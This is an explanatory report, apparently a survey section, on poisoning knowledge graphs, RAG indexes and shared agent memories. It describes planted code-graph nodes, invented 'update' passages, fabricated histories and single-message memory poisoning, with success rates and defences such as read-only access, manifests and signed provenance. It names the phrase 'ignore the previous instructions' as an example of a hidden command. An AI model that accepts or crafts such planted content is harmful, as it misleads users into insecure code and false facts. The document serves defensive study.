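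A model can reject a planted answer that conflicts with its background knowledge. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) gives examples from a defense in which owners plant false facts in their own graph to make stolen copies worthless. With the false facts in place, the system failed on most of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and slightly more often on questions that needed three steps than on those that needed one. The model still answered some questions correctly, for instance by using the background knowledge that a film has only one release date, even though it was instructed to use only the retrieved material.

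Private data removes the protection a model gets from already knowing the answer. Canedo replaced the triples for each question with those for an entirely different question, and let six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, use their own knowledge as well. F1 fell from 62.7 to 23.1. With the wrong triples, F1 was 55.1 on questions a model could already answer without a graph and 0.6 on the rest. Canedo warns against treating this as a poisoning experiment, because the swap also removed the true facts and the replacements weren't chosen to deceive. The gap still matters for agents that read a company's internal records, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

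### Six attacks on a working code graph

Zhao and colleagues attacked research systems on public questions. In May 2026, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues published the results of attacking a graph that a company was using. The imaginary sanitiser in the 42-million-node code graph was one of their six scenarios.

| What the agent was asked about | Change to the graph | What the agent then reported |
|---|---|---|
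| The latest version of a software package | 3 nodes: a fake version 99.0.1, a fake successor package and a project that uses both | The fakes were the current version and its replacement |
| A program's indirect dependencies | 3 nodes leading through a trustworthy-sounding package to a malicious library | The library was a legitimate dependency |
| Protection against SQL injection | 3 nodes, including the sanitiser | The risk appeared to be mitigated |
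| Collection of security events | 4 nodes that send the events to an attacker's address | The events were being monitored |
| Established coding patterns | 6 nodes that present insecure code as standard practice | Developers should follow the pattern |
| The safety of an existing function | No new nodes; false properties on one function | The flaw had been fixed |

Five of the scenarios create nodes. The researchers ran these on the working graph itself and deleted all 19 nodes afterwards. Before adding the nodes, they used ordinary read queries to learn how the graph was organised, how its functions were named and what an agent would probably search for, so that the planted nodes followed the same conventions.

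In the package scenario, the agent correctly picked the highest version number and took a name ending in "v2" to be an official successor. Both entries pointed to addresses the attacker controlled. The attack works even if the registry that distributes the real package is secure, because the agent looked up the package in the graph instead of in the registry.

The last scenario is harder to spot because the function is real. It entered the graph through the normal import process, and only its properties are false, including a record of a security team review. In a separate test, three models accepted false properties like these in every valid trial when they saw only the current values.

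An attacker may not need to change any facts in the graph. *Hop-Decayed Influence* (2026) describes an attack on the summaries and scores that GraphRAG systems store alongside a graph to guide their searches. The attack changes which parts of the graph a system visits but leaves the triples alone, so a defender who compared every triple with its source would miss it. According to the paper, representative systems keep these summaries and scores in plain files or unprotected caches, with no separate check for tampering.

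### Nine models and one question

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues measured how often models accept the sanitiser by giving nine of them a tool for querying a code graph. Five models were from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two from Google, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether the request handler was protected against SQL injection. The model called the tool itself, but the tool always returned the three planted functions, regardless of the query's wording. The researchers later repeated the test with a live poisoned database and got matching results.

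Each of the nine models went through 30 trials with the planted claim. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the claim in the other 269. They also accepted the fake package version in all 270 trials. The pattern is clear across the nine models, but the rate for any single model is less certain, because 30 acceptances in 30 trials give a 95% confidence interval of 88% to 100%.

These totals depend on how the researchers counted mixed replies. Two raters sorted the replies into trusting, sceptical and mixed, and the researchers then counted a mixed reply as trusting if it accepted the claim and only added caveats. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 replies were of this kind. If only the replies that the raters labelled trusting count, its rate is 80%, and the other eight models stay at 100%. The reclassification seems reasonable for a system that reads only the yes or no, but a person who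 reads the caveats might take more care.

The question and the quality of the plant mattered far more than the scoring. The researchers varied both with three of the models:

| Test | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no question, competent plant | 100% (80% strict) | 100% | 100% |
| Open-ended question, competent plant | 3.3% | 6.9% | 55.2% |
| Yes/no question, basic plant | 31.6% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
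| Yes/no question, crude plant | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The open-ended version asked the model to analyse the function's security, without mentioning SQL injection. The replies were longer and more hedged, and far fewer of them committed to the false claim. The models may not have detected the fake, since a reply can avoid a verdict without doubting the data. The researchers consider yes/no questions the most common way for an agent to query such a graph, but they did not measure this. It is plausible for automated checks, where a program needs a definite result before it can continue. When defending an agent, it is useful to look at the questions it actually asks, because the share of replies that committed to the false claim ranged from 3% to 100% with the same planted nodes.

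A crude planted entry had a name that sounded like a hacking tool, and no model accepted it. A basic one had a sensible name but some other giveaway, such as the wrong file extension. A competent one followed the graph's naming conventions and mentioned OWASP, a well-known publisher of security guidance. Models evidently read what a tool returns and can reject something that looks wrong. But a basic entry is easy to make competent, because anyone who can query the graph can copy its naming style and add a mention of OWASP.

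The three models also resisted the insecure coding patterns, accepting them in only 0% to 20% of trials (ten per model). They recognised hardcoded passwords and disabled certificate checks as bad practice regardless of the recommendations in the graph. This protection comes from general knowledge about code, so it would not help against a false statement that is harmless in itself, such as that one function calls another.

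The agent could accept a planted claim even when it found no support for it elsewhere. In a follow-up to the sanitiser scenario, the agent also searched the company's work records and found no trace of the function. It kept its conclusion and remarked that "not all code changes are tracked in work items". Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test people, so their results cannot show that AI agents are easier to fool than analysts who see the same data. If people would do no better, the weakness lies in the graph, and a more careful model will not remove it.

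### The same data through a tool

GPT-5.1 accepted the planted call chain in none of 30 trials when the researchers put it in the user's message as ordinary text. It accepted the chain every time when it arrived in a message labelled as a tool result or through a real tool call. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o accepted it in at least 96.7% of trials whichever way it arrived.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues conclude that pasting poisoned data into a prompt can make a vulnerable model look safe. This is a sound warning for anyone testing an agent, but it is less certain that the tool channel itself caused the change. In earlier pasted-text trials, the planted names began with a label marking them as part of a security test, so that the team could find and delete them afterwards. GPT-5.1 accepted the claim in all 20 trials with that label and in none of the 20 without it. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the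 same reversal. It is not obvious why the words "security test" made the models more likely to accept the claim rather than less.

GPT-5.1's resistance to pasted text was therefore fragile, and changing a name could remove it as completely as switching from pasted text to a real tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro also became easier to persuade through pasted text when more entries supported the planted claim. It accepted the claim in none of 30 trials with a single planted node, in 53% with three supporting entries, and in 80% with five. The added entries included fake references to a code review and a penetration test. Through a real tool, Gemini accepted the claim every time with only the basic three nodes.

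### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the nine-model test on models released since. The closest recent evidence concerns tables. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) placed a program between an agent and its tools that altered correct results. For example, when the agent asked which shop had the highest revenue, the program returned the right amount with the wrong shop's name. On 118 tasks, a GPT model succeeded 92% to 99% of the time with unaltered results and 59% to 67% with altered ones, depending on the software framework around it. On a smaller set of numerical tasks in one framework, success fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini and to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

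These agents did better than the ones that read the poisoned code graph, but they had an easier task. In 14% to 26% of the GPT runs, the agent never received an altered result. In the other runs, the program altered only the first suitable result and left the source tables intact, so an agent that queried them again could get the correct data. A planted triple, by contrast, is part of the source, so the same query returns it every time until someone removes it.

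In Bronder's colour-code experiment, a false tool result misled the more recent Claude Opus 5 in only some of the trials, which suggests that newer models may accept such results less consistently than older ones. But the task was artificial and let the model abstain, so it provides little evidence of how a model would handle a security question backed by a plausible call chain.

### Changing the question instead of the graph

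An attacker who cannot write to a knowledge graph may still be able to influence the queries people send to it. Xi and colleagues tested this method alongside ROAR's planted facts. For example, a malware author can add irrelevant behaviour to the malware. If an analyst includes that behaviour in a query about how to stop the malware, the extra condition pulls the answer towards the wrong remedy. For the Chrome questions, the attacker's answer reached the top five in 70% of cases with this method and an untouched graph, 59% with planted facts alone, and 72% with both. Influencing queries may have worked better than planting a fixed set of facts because Xi and colleagues optimised the misleading evidence separately for each query.

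A second study, *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA* (Kumar and Mishra, August 2026), showed that harmless-looking changes to a question's wording can be enough to make a system answer wrongly. Kumar and Mishra had a language model rewrite questions, for instance by reversing the order of the steps or adding a distracting condition, and checked against the graph that the correct answers stayed the same. Their main target, GNN-RAG, starts from the entities named in the question, selects the nearby part of the graph with a method based on random walks, and then uses a neural network to search that part for the answer. Rewording the questions cut GNN-RAG's accuracy on CWQ from 52.9% to 0.68%.

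To find out which stage had failed, Kumar and Mishra gave the system the reworded question with the part of the graph selected for the original question. Accuracy returned to 52.8%, so the neural network could handle the new wording and the selection step had caused the errors. For 74% of the reworded questions, the selected part of the graph contained the correct answer, but usually no usable path to it. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues' attack adds a path to a wrong answer.

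Part of the fall in accuracy may come from a difference in how the runs chose their starting entities, rather than from the attack. A milder attack, which only replaced relation words with synonyms, reduced accuracy to 20.3%, and Kumar and Mishra attribute that drop mainly to this difference. GNN-RAG also uses Llama 2 to write its answers, so its language model is as old as RoG's.

Other designs held up much better. EPR-KGQA, which looks for small patterns of connected facts in a single pass, still ranked a correct answer first for 59.2% of the reworded CWQ questions, close to its normal performance. GMT-KBQA, which translates the question into a formal query, lost only 4.5 points. GNN-RAG itself lost only 6.9 points on MetaQA, a set of questions about films, where it takes the whole neighbourhood of the named entity instead of relying on random walks. But ExplaiGNN, which searches Wikidata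 in several rounds, fell from 33.9% to 9.8%. Restricting who can edit a graph has no effect on any of these attacks, because the attacker never changes the graph.

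## Poisoning an index through the documents it is built from

An attacker who cannot edit a graph or log in to a database may still be able to publish a web page, change a wiki article or send the agent a message. Software then crawls or records the text, cuts it into passages and, in GraphRAG, extracts entities and relations from them. The attacker usually sees none of these steps, but has to write text that still misleads the agent after them.

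### Being retrieved and being believed

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) sets two conditions for a planted passage. It must be among the few passages that the system retrieves for the target question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). The passage has a separate piece of text for each condition. If the attacker cannot see inside the system, the passage opens with the target question itself, which brings the passage's embedding closer to the question's. A language model writes the rest of the passage to support the false answer.

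*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines *E*ₖ(*Q*; *D′*) as the *k* documents in the poisoned collection *D′* that the retriever ranks closest to a question *Q*. The attack succeeds if LLM(*Q*, *E*ₖ(*Q*; *D′*)), the model's output given the question and those documents, is the attacker's answer. More elaborate retrieval does not necessarily prevent this. PoisonedRAG still succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions against advanced designs, including CRAG, which uses a small extra model to assess the retrieved documents.

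A planted document can rank high in the search results and still fail to make a model give the attacker's answer. Lu and colleagues compared several attacks, allowing each one planted document per question. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a PoisonedRAG document ranked first for 90% of the questions, but the four models tested gave the attacker's answer to only 30% to 46%. ToxicRAG documents ranked first for only 47% of the questions, but the models gave the attacker's answer to 86% to 91%. The ranking figures are approximate because they count any planted document, including one written for a different question. Even so, checking only whether planted text reaches the top of the results would be a poor measure of the danger.

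The retriever selects passages by their similarity to the question and, in GraphRAG, by how well an entity is connected to others. When passages disagree, models often favour the one that seems most recent or best supported. An attacker can fake all these signals in text, and the attacks below differ mainly in which ones they fake.

### One document per question

In its usual setting, PoisonedRAG can plant several passages for each question, which makes it easier to crowd out the true ones. A single planted passage has to outweigh whatever else the retriever fetches. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li et al., 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a question whose answer is Kosovo. If one planted passage gives the answer as Nagorno-Karabakh, "Kosovo" still appears in several of the other retrieved passages, and the model also learned the correct answer in training.

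Their attack, AuthChain, builds the passage in stages. A language model extracts what the question asks for, the entities it mentions and the relations between them, then drafts a passage that gives the false answer in those terms. The software uses another prompt to check that the draft covers every entity and relation, and revises it until it does, which took 1.3 rounds on average. It then adds a recent date and an endorsement from a suitable institution. The finished passage appears to answer the whole question in one place, whereas the true evidence for a multi-step question is often spread over several documents.

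Chang and colleagues tested the attack on 100 questions from each of three sets: Natural Questions, the web-search set MS-MARCO, and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The retriever fetched five passages per question. The table shows attack success rates averaged over six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with one planted passage per question.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG | AuthChain |
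|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| MS-MARCO | 44.8% | 81.5% |
| Natural Questions | 56.2% | 77.8% |

These rates count any reply that contains the attacker's answer, so a reply that mentioned both the true and the false answer would count as a successful attack. Rewording the questions made little difference, but a preceding conversation on the same subject reduced AuthChain's success rate with GPT-3.5 from 74–90% to 54–61%. The researchers suspect that the earlier turns supplied some evidence for the correct answer.

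The invented endorsement had a surprisingly large effect, even when most of the passages were true. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues mixed true and false passages for 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents. When three quarters of the passages were true, GPT-4o gave the false answer in only 2.5% of cases. Adding the institutional endorsement and date to the false passages raised this to 46.1%.

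The researchers also tested two defences and describe AuthChain as strongly effective against both, but their results suggest the defences help more than that description implies. InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the retrieved documents support an answer, cut the attack's average success rate from about 82% to 42%. AstuteRAG, which compares the documents with the model's own knowledge, cut it to 33%. This is a real improvement, but it is not sufficient for an agent that takes actions, because a third of the attacks still work. AstuteRAG would probably help less with a company's private records, which the model does not know.

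### Presenting the false answer as an update

Another way to counter a true answer is to acknowledge it but call it out of date. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack of this kind that also plants one passage per question. The simpler of its two versions fills in a fixed template that contrasts the old answer with a supposedly current one. The other has a language model rewrite the result so that it looks less like a template.

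ToxicRAG, published in September 2026, presents the update as a story. Its document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and reports that several authorities now agree on the new one. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The actor was Greg Wise, but the planted document claims that an archive found an error in the old cast lists and that film historians now credit Hugh Grant. Before the attacker plants the document, a language model reads it and answers the question. If the model does not give the attacker's answer, the software revises the text, up to twice by default.

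In the planted story, sources that name Greg Wise are repeating an old mistake. This gives the model a reason to dismiss a genuine cast list if the retriever also fetches one. Retrieving more true passages may therefore do less to correct the model than it would against a plain false claim.

ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA questions and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO questions. The small test indexes seriously limit what these rates show. The Natural Questions index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages, compared with 2.7 million in the full collection, and the researchers added 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half of the index was poisoned. The HotpotQA index had 200 genuine passages and the MS-MARCO index had 9,139. In the MS-MARCO index, where planted documents had the most competition, at least one reached the top five for only 66% of the questions.

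The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each result came from a single run. In another run with the same model, retriever and settings, ToxicRAG succeeded on 71% of Natural Questions instead of 88%. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's lead of 0 to 11 points over the best rival attack. The results are good evidence that an invented update can mislead these models, but they are too weak to show that ToxicRAG's version is better than AuthChain's or CorruptRAG's.

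### Why building a graph blunts the simple attack

Liang and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded less often against GraphRAG than against plain RAG. Its success rate fell from 97.4% to 68.4% on questions about computer security, and from 88.4% to 57.6% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several steps.

Extraction provides part of the protection. The model that builds the graph in GraphRAG may drop or correct an isolated false claim, whereas in plain RAG the model reads the planted passage word for word. Retrieval from the graph then favors well-connected entities. Both steps make a false claim that appears in only one passage and has few links less likely to reach the model that writes the answer.

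Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *KEPo* what happens to each part of a typical planted passage. The opening repeats the question, which helps in a similarity search but provides no complete triple, because a question does not state a fact. The false claim that follows may yield a triple, but its links to the rest of the graph are weak, and it often ends up in a small community of its own that the system ranks low. Hidden commands also do badly, because "ignore the previous instructions" names no entities or relations worth adding to a graph.

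This protection depends on how the system searches. GraphRAG's local search looks for individual nodes and edges that resemble the question. Its global search ranks whole communities by how relevant their summaries are, and one planted passage can change little in a large community's summary. Chen and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG's average success rate over three sets of questions was 79.8% against plain RAG, 40.1% against local search and 10.7% against global search.

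The drop is much larger in their tests than in those of Liang and colleagues, so no single number describes the benefit of building a graph. Still, both studies found a drop. The protection is also partly accidental, because GraphRAG's developers built the graph to answer questions that span many documents. Nothing in the process checks whether a well-connected claim is true.

### A relation that many questions share

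GRAGPoison, the attack Liang and colleagues designed for GraphRAG, exploits the same connections. The edge from Stuxnet to DLL injection, for example, can be a step in answering many questions about the malware, such as how to detect or stop it. An attacker who changes that step can mislead the system on all of them without writing a separate passage for each.

The attack first finds relations that several target questions share and chooses a false relation to compete with each one, such as an edge from Stuxnet to a different technique. Because the attacker cannot delete the true edge, the attack then adds supporting relations around the false technique to make it look like an established part of the subject and rank higher in the search. Finally, a language model writes a coherent text containing all of these relations, so that GraphRAG extracts them through its normal process.

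In the Stuxnet case, an agent would follow the false edge to the second technique, then a true edge to a countermeasure against that technique. The countermeasure might be real and well documented but do nothing against Stuxnet.

Liang and colleagues report untargeted success rates of up to 98%, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. Most of their tests assumed that the attacker knew the graph, but this mattered little, because the attack reached 96.4% without that assumption.

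For geographic questions with GPT-4o, GRAGPoison used 104.7 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with 154.2 for the baseline attack. The 68% that the researchers report is the amount of text used relative to the baseline, so the saving was about a third. With GPT-4o, the saving was smaller on the other sets of questions.

Chen and colleagues had much less success with GRAGPoison, measuring success rates of 53.8% against GraphRAG's local search and 10.7% against global search. They used different questions and counted only replies that supported the attacker's chosen answer, a stricter test. Their set-up may also have given GRAGPoison fewer shared relations to exploit. Even so, 98% is better treated as the result under favourable conditions than as a typical rate.

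### An invented history

Chen and colleagues adapted the idea of a false update to graphs in an attack called KEPo. They assume the attacker can ask the system questions and publish text where its crawler will find it, but has no access to its database or models.

1. The attacker asks the target question, notes the system's answer, and works out the fact behind it and when that fact was true.
2. A language model writes a false event that supports the attacker's answer and dates it to the day of the attack.
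3. The model invents a sequence of developments that leads from the true fact to the false event.
4. It also invents an earlier stage that leads up to the true fact, and adds sources and background.

If the question is where a company has its head office, the poisoned text could describe the founders' first premises, then the real address, then a merger and a relocation that never happened. Because the text includes the real address, the extracted graph connects the false address to an entity already in the graph. The model can then infer from the dates that the false address is the latest one.

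The researchers explain the attack with conditional perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text *Y* is to a language model that has already read *X*:

C-PPL(*Y* | *X*) = *p*(*Y* | *X*)^(−1/|*Y*|)

Here |*Y*| is the number of tokens in *Y*. Let *f* be the true fact, *f*\* the false one and *L* the invented path between them. A bare contradiction has a low probability *p*(*f*\* | *f*) and therefore a high perplexity. With the path included, the probability becomes

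*p*(*L*, *f*\* | *f*) = *p*(*f*\* | *L*, *f*) × *p*(*L* | *f*) ≈ *p*(*L* | *f*)

because the false fact is the natural ending once the path has led up to it. Chen and colleagues then assume that the path is more predictable from the true fact than the bare contradiction would be. Since the longer text also spreads its improbability over more tokens, its perplexity is lower.

This argument is about how predictable the wording is. A merger followed by a relocation cannot be more likely to happen than the relocation alone, but a language model may predict the longer story more easily. A defence that flags surprising text may then pass an elaborate lie more readily than a crude one.

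Chen and colleagues compared four attacks on plain RAG and three graph-based systems. LightRAG is a lighter variant of GraphRAG with its own local and global searches, and HippoRAG 2 is a graph system modelled on memory. The table shows the attacks' average success rates over three question sets: MuSiQue, one about stories, and one about medicine.

| System | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | GRAGPoison | KEPo |
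|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 79.8% | 79.9% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 18.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 57.8% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 52.4% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

KEPo has no advantage on plain RAG, where every attack works about equally well, but it leads on all the graph systems. CorruptRAG was designed for plain RAG and has no special mechanism for connecting its claims to a graph, yet its average matches or beats GRAGPoison's on every system. A claim that the old answer is outdated apparently survives extraction quite well.

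Some of these successes came from questions that the system would have got wrong anyway. When Chen and colleagues counted only questions that GraphRAG had answered correctly before the attack, KEPo's rate for local search fell from 72.2% to 63.1%. The averages also combine very different results from each set of questions. In global search, KEPo succeeded on 41.6% of the story questions and 43.3% of the medical ones, but only 10.3% of those from MuSiQue.

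The invented history accounts for much of the effect. On the story questions with LightRAG, removing both parts of the path reduced KEPo's success rate from 63.3% to 36.6% in local search and from 50.7% to 29.3% in global search. The attack does not need much text or a powerful model. Its success rate grew little once the planted text passed about 100 words, and in local search, texts written by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, worked almost as well as those written by GPT-4o.

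An attacker with several target questions can also link the planted texts so that their false entities form a larger community. This raised the average success rate for GraphRAG's global search only from 31.7% to 33.1%. The rate was slightly lower with eight linked texts than with fewer, probably because the texts became less related as more were added.

Three common defences hardly affected KEPo. Chen and colleagues tried rewording the user's question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out suspicious passages. In global search on the story questions, the attack's success rate stayed between 41.0% and 41.5%, compared with 41.6% without a defence. The last two defences were poorly suited to KEPo because they mainly target prompt injection, and KEPo's texts contain no commands. Chen and colleagues did not test any defence that checks whether the events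 described in those texts happened.

### Damaging the connections

The attacks described so far add text to promote a particular answer. An attacker who can alter existing documents can instead damage the graph that the system builds from them. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) describes a targeted attack and one meant to make the whole system less accurate. The second slightly rewords the source documents so that the extraction step produces different entities and relations.

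The study measures the damage with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges two graphs share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. Identical graphs score 1. After the attack on LightRAG, the clean and poisoned graphs scored as low as 0.0789, so they shared only about 8% of their combined edges. The total number of edges fell much less, so a defender who watched only the graph's size could miss most of the change.

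Chen and colleagues left this attack out of their comparison because it requires the attacker to see the documents in the database. That is hard with a private collection but much easier with an index of a public wiki, where the attacker can read and edit the articles the crawler collects.

LogicPoison also attacks the graph's structure, by corrupting the logical connections needed to answer multi-step questions. Checking individual answers may reveal little about such an attack, because the damage is in the connections between facts.

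### One message to a shared memory

When several people share an agent's memory graph, one user can plant an entry that later misleads another. *ShadowMerge* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) showed that one ordinary message can be enough. The attacker has a normal user account, cannot see the graph, and knows only what kind of question other users are likely to ask.

A false statement that would work in a plain text memory often fails in a graph memory. The system may not extract a relation from the statement, may attach the relation to the wrong entity, or may leave it out of the few relations it later retrieves. ShadowMerge avoids these failures by imitating a true relation in the graph. If the graph contains (*a*, *r*⁺, *v*⁺), where *a* is the entity, *r*⁺ the type of relation and *v*⁺ the value, the attacker tries to add (*a*, *r*⁻, *v*⁻). The system treats *r*⁻ as the same type of relation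 as *r*⁺, but *v*⁻ contradicts *v*⁺.

In one example, a user asks a medical assistant whether increased nitric oxide is crucial to certain effects of the drug rosiglitazone. The correct answer is yes, but the attacker's message leads the system to attach a false relation to the nitric oxide entity, that the increase is not crucial. The memory keeps both this relation and the correct one without resolving the contradiction, and a later question about nitric oxide can retrieve both.

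The attack software tries to write a message that maximises the probability that the system will both store the relation in the right place and retrieve it for the target question. Because the attacker cannot see the real graph, the software builds a stand-in from public data. It uses this to choose first an entity that future questions are likely to mention, then a conflicting relation, and then natural wording that should survive extraction. Replacing the method for any one of these three choices with a simpler one reduced the average success rate from 91.3% to between 54% and 57%.

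Luo and colleagues tested the attack on Mem0, a widely used memory framework, using GPT-5.5 both to run the agent and to extract the graph. They ran 113 poisoning experiments with five target questions each. The tasks came from three public sets covering medical questions, shopping recommendations and workplace tool use.

| Attack | Medical questions | Shopping | Tool use | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
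| Plain false statement | 35.0% | 44.1% | 7.6% | 28.9% |
| GRAGPoison, adapted to messages | 13.0% | 62.5% | 55.0% | 43.5% |
| ShadowMerge | 94.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 93.8% |

In the tool-use tests, an attack counted as successful only if the agent gave the wrong answer and also put the attacker's value into a tool call. Accuracy on unrelated tasks fell only slightly, from 98.4% before poisoning to 97.3% after, so a general check of the agent's performance would probably not reveal the attack.

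The memory stored the planted relation and attached it to the right entity in 95.8% of cases and retrieved it in 94.8%. The agent gave the attacker's answer in 93.8%, so almost every planted relation that was retrieved succeeded. On a smaller sample with other models answering the questions instead of GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of cases with DeepSeek-V4 Pro and 95.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a smaller test on another memory system, Graphiti, which covered only the tool-use tasks, it succeeded in 80%.

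Rewriting each suspicious message before storing it did not help on average: the attack success rate was 91.3% with or without rewriting. A faithful rewrite keeps the entity, the relation and the false value, which are the only parts the graph needs. Luo and colleagues suggest recording who wrote each relation and checking each new one for contradictions, but they did not test these measures.

Each memory in the experiments contained 20 unrelated interactions, then only one honest interaction about the target entity, and then the attacker's message. Later increasing the unrelated interactions to 40 made little difference, but the researchers did not test a memory in which many users had already confirmed the true value. A busy shared memory might contain much more evidence for the true value, and the rate could be well below 93.8%. The attack also depends on users sharing a memory, because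 if each user has a separate one, the attacker's message reaches nobody else.

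## Controlling writes and recording where facts come from

The attacker who misled other users through a shared memory needed only an ordinary account and one message. Prevention therefore starts with letting fewer people and programs write to a source. Some still need access to keep the source up to date, so the defender also has to decide which documents to accept and record where each fact came from.

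### Closing write paths

The easiest step is to give the agent a read-only login. Neo4j has a read-only role, and Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues say that switching an agent's tools to it typically takes one change to the database connection settings. That change would have prevented anyone from creating the fake sanitiser through those tools. The protection works with any model and never rejects a true fact. But imports and administrators' sessions can still write to the graph, and a read-only login doesn't suit an agent that has to save what it learns.

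Giving separate logins to the people and programs that still need to write lets the defender see who made a change and withdraw one person's rights without cutting off everyone else. If they all share one login, the database log shows the same name beside every change. Even with separate logins, an employee with legitimate write access, or malware using that employee's saved token, can still plant an entry.

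The programs that write to a knowledge graph or index need the kind of review that companies already give their code. If a code graph accepts changes only from an import job that reads the reviewed repository, an attacker has to get a fake function past a code reviewer before it can appear in the graph. Changes to the import job's settings need the same approval, or the attacker can point the job at another repository. This review doesn't check each imported fact, so a supplier's feed that was accurate when it was approved can later deliver false entries.

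### Admitting documents from an approved list

Software that screens new entries for suspicious text can catch hidden commands but still miss false facts. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested such screening on Aegis, an open-source memory for agents. Aegis's four-stage screening caught 83% of hidden commands in one test set and wrongly flagged only 1.5% of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words. But it accepted all 360 false memories that Karunanidhi wrote to it. In one, an assistant told a user with 20 playlists that they had 15. The exchange was worded normally, so a screener would need to already know the correct number to detect the error.

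Comparing a new entry with existing ones catches more, but some poisoned records still get through. Across 1,227 test cases, *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that checking records for consistency as they were written stopped many false records that were harmful on their own. The checks were unreliable against records that looked harmless until the agent retrieved them together or a particular situation triggered them.

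Defenders can screen documents without judging their content by checking them against a manifest, a list of approved documents and their hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's exact contents. Before indexing a file, software computes its hash and rejects the file if the hash is not on the list. Changing one digit in a building standard changes the hash, so an attacker can't swap in an altered copy under the same name.

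He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, built a manifest for a system that answers questions about UK building rules. In that experiment the software used the manifest at retrieval, after it had indexed everything. It gave each passage a trust score:

*S*(trust) = *w*₁*S*(source) + *w*₂*S*(hash) − *w*₃*S*(new)

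The first two terms raise the score of a passage whose file is on the manifest and whose hash matches. The third lowers the score of a passage that the software cannot trace to the manifest. Every approved passage scored 2 and every planted one scored −1, so the planted passages fell below the cut-off for inclusion in the prompt. The filter reduced attack success from 16% to 2%, but it would also have excluded a genuine new amendment.

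The thesis therefore recommends checking documents before indexing them, which it did not test, and treating the right to add documents as a privileged role. Someone then has to approve each official amendment promptly, because users of such a system need new rules most. A document can also already contain an error or a lie when someone approves it. A manifest works poorly for a source that changes every second, such as live Wikidata, but a company can record the hash of a weekly dump and load only that copy.

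### Recording the source of one triple

A manifest covers whole documents, but an agent usually receives single facts. Suppose that on 3 March an import job uses a gazetteer (a directory of places) to add the triple (Cardiff, located in, Wales) to a graph. Several formats can record the gazetteer, the job and the date alongside the triple. Most of these formats are built on RDF, the web's standard way of writing triples.

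| Format | What it adds to the Cardiff triple | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata reference | A note on the statement that names the gazetteer and the date someone consulted it | A query for the bare triple leaves it out |
| Named graph | A fourth element that puts the triple in a labelled group, such as "gazetteer import, 3 March" | All triples in the group share one record |
| RDF-star | Further triples about the whole triple, such as its source and date | Details from two sources can get mixed up |
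| RDF 1.2 | A separate node for each source's claim, linked to the triple | Older databases may not support it |
| Nanopublication | A small package with the triple, its provenance and details of who published the package | A package for every fact takes much more space |

The difference between RDF-star and RDF 1.2 matters when a second source supports the same fact. If a web page read in June also puts Cardiff in Wales, RDF-star attaches both sources and both dates to one triple, and nothing shows which date belongs to which source. In RDF 1.2, the gazetteer's claim and the web page's claim are separate nodes, each with its own date. Both formats also let a database record a source's claim without adding it to the graph as a fact, which is useful for holding a new entry until someone has checked it.

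These formats determine where the provenance goes, and PROV, a model from the World Wide Web Consortium, supplies a vocabulary for it. PROV distinguishes entities, activities and agents. In this example, the triple and the gazetteer are entities, the import on 3 March is the activity that used the gazetteer to generate the triple, and the company that runs the import is the responsible agent. A defender who later learns that the gazetteer was wrong can follow these links to every triple that came from it.

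A Wikidata reference records only part of a statement's origin. The account that added the statement appears in the page's edit history, so a defender needs both records.

### What a signature proves

Anyone who can edit a triple can usually edit its provenance too. The researchers who attacked the code graph did this when they gave a real function a false security review. A digital signature makes such a change detectable. The import job computes a hash of the triple and its provenance, then signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this record.

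If an attacker changes a signed record to say that Cardiff is in England instead of Wales, the signature check fails. But if the import job copies the same error from a gazetteer and signs it, the check succeeds. As long as the signing key stays secret, a valid signature proves who wrote the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the record is true. It also doesn't prove that the record is current or that no records are missing, because an attacker can restore an old signed record or delete a true one.

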